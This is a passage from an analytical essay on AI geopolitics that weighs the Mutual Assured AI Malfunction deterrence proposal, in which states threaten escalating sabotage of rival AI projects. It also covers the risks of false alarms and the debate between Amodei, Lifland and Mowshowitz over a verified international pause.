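A state could also threaten to attack a project it thinks is about to give its rival control of the world. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the leading powers are already moving into this situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. They argue that neither state has much to gain from a bid for dominance if each knows the other would sabotage it.

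The threatened attacks would escalate in steps. A state would first spy, then secretly interfere with training runs, for example by having insiders or hackers corrupt data or damage equipment. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or openly bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

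One advantage of the proposal over a treaty is that it doesn't need the rival's signature. It also uses the same fear of being overtaken that makes a race dangerous. But the comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness, because a nuclear state deters an attack by promising to respond afterward, while under this proposal a state would have to strike first, based on what it thought its rival was about to achieve.

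That makes mistakes likely. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any month that a rival is about to gain lasting dominance. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would recognise such a project 90 per cent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other months. Only about 15 per cent of their alarms would be genuine. A state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that posed no such threat, and its rival might respond with a wider war.

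Defenders can answer that the first steps are mild, so a state could investigate an alarm before doing anything violent. This helps, but a secret attack can look like the start of a larger one, especially if it also damages hospitals or the power grid. States may also disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. A developer that uses AI for a growing share of its research never crosses an obvious line, so its rival could attack too early or wait too long.

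A state could also cheat by spreading a project across several sites or moving it underground, and better security against theft would make sabotage harder too. An attack that destroys chips may leave the research intact, so the project could restart within months. Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certain success. If there is a good chance that an attack would set a state back a year, the state may prefer to accept inspections. The threat would then support an agreement, but it would need to come with a clear promise not to attack states that accept inspections.

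The proposal is more convincing as an account of a real danger than as a safe policy. States may well try to sabotage each other's projects if they think the stakes are high enough, which is a good reason to agree on warning signs and set up the hotline before a crisis. Relying on the threat of sabotage to keep the pace slow would mean accepting a continual risk of war over evidence that neither side could fully trust.

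### Whether a general pause is necessary

Amodei still believes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, sees great benefits in it, and believes it can be built safely. He wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he also wants firm export controls and a slower pace at home. Lifland expects the safety work to take far longer than the American lead will last, so he concludes that making the risk very small probably requires an international agreement.

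Amodei has a good case that a general pause was infeasible in late 2026. Nobody had built all the tools needed to verify one, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed on little more than a hotline. But a pause could become feasible, and the letter he signed in July asked governments to help make it so. Mowshowitz adds that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions in the meantime, and that it has other ways to restrain China.

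Whether a pause is undesirable depends on how much risk is acceptable. In the earlier example of a 20 per cent risk that halves every year, using up a six-month lead lowers the risk only to about 14 per cent. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would require China to slow down as well, because the American lead is too short. Lifland is right that very low risk requires an agreement, unless safety research reduces risk much faster than in this example. The agreement could begin as a joint limit on training, with a complete stop only if the limit proved too weak.

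The two countries could begin by testing chip counts and monitoring devices at a few data centres on each side. A trial would not reduce either country's lead, and before either had to rely on a longer delay, both would learn whether they could verify it.
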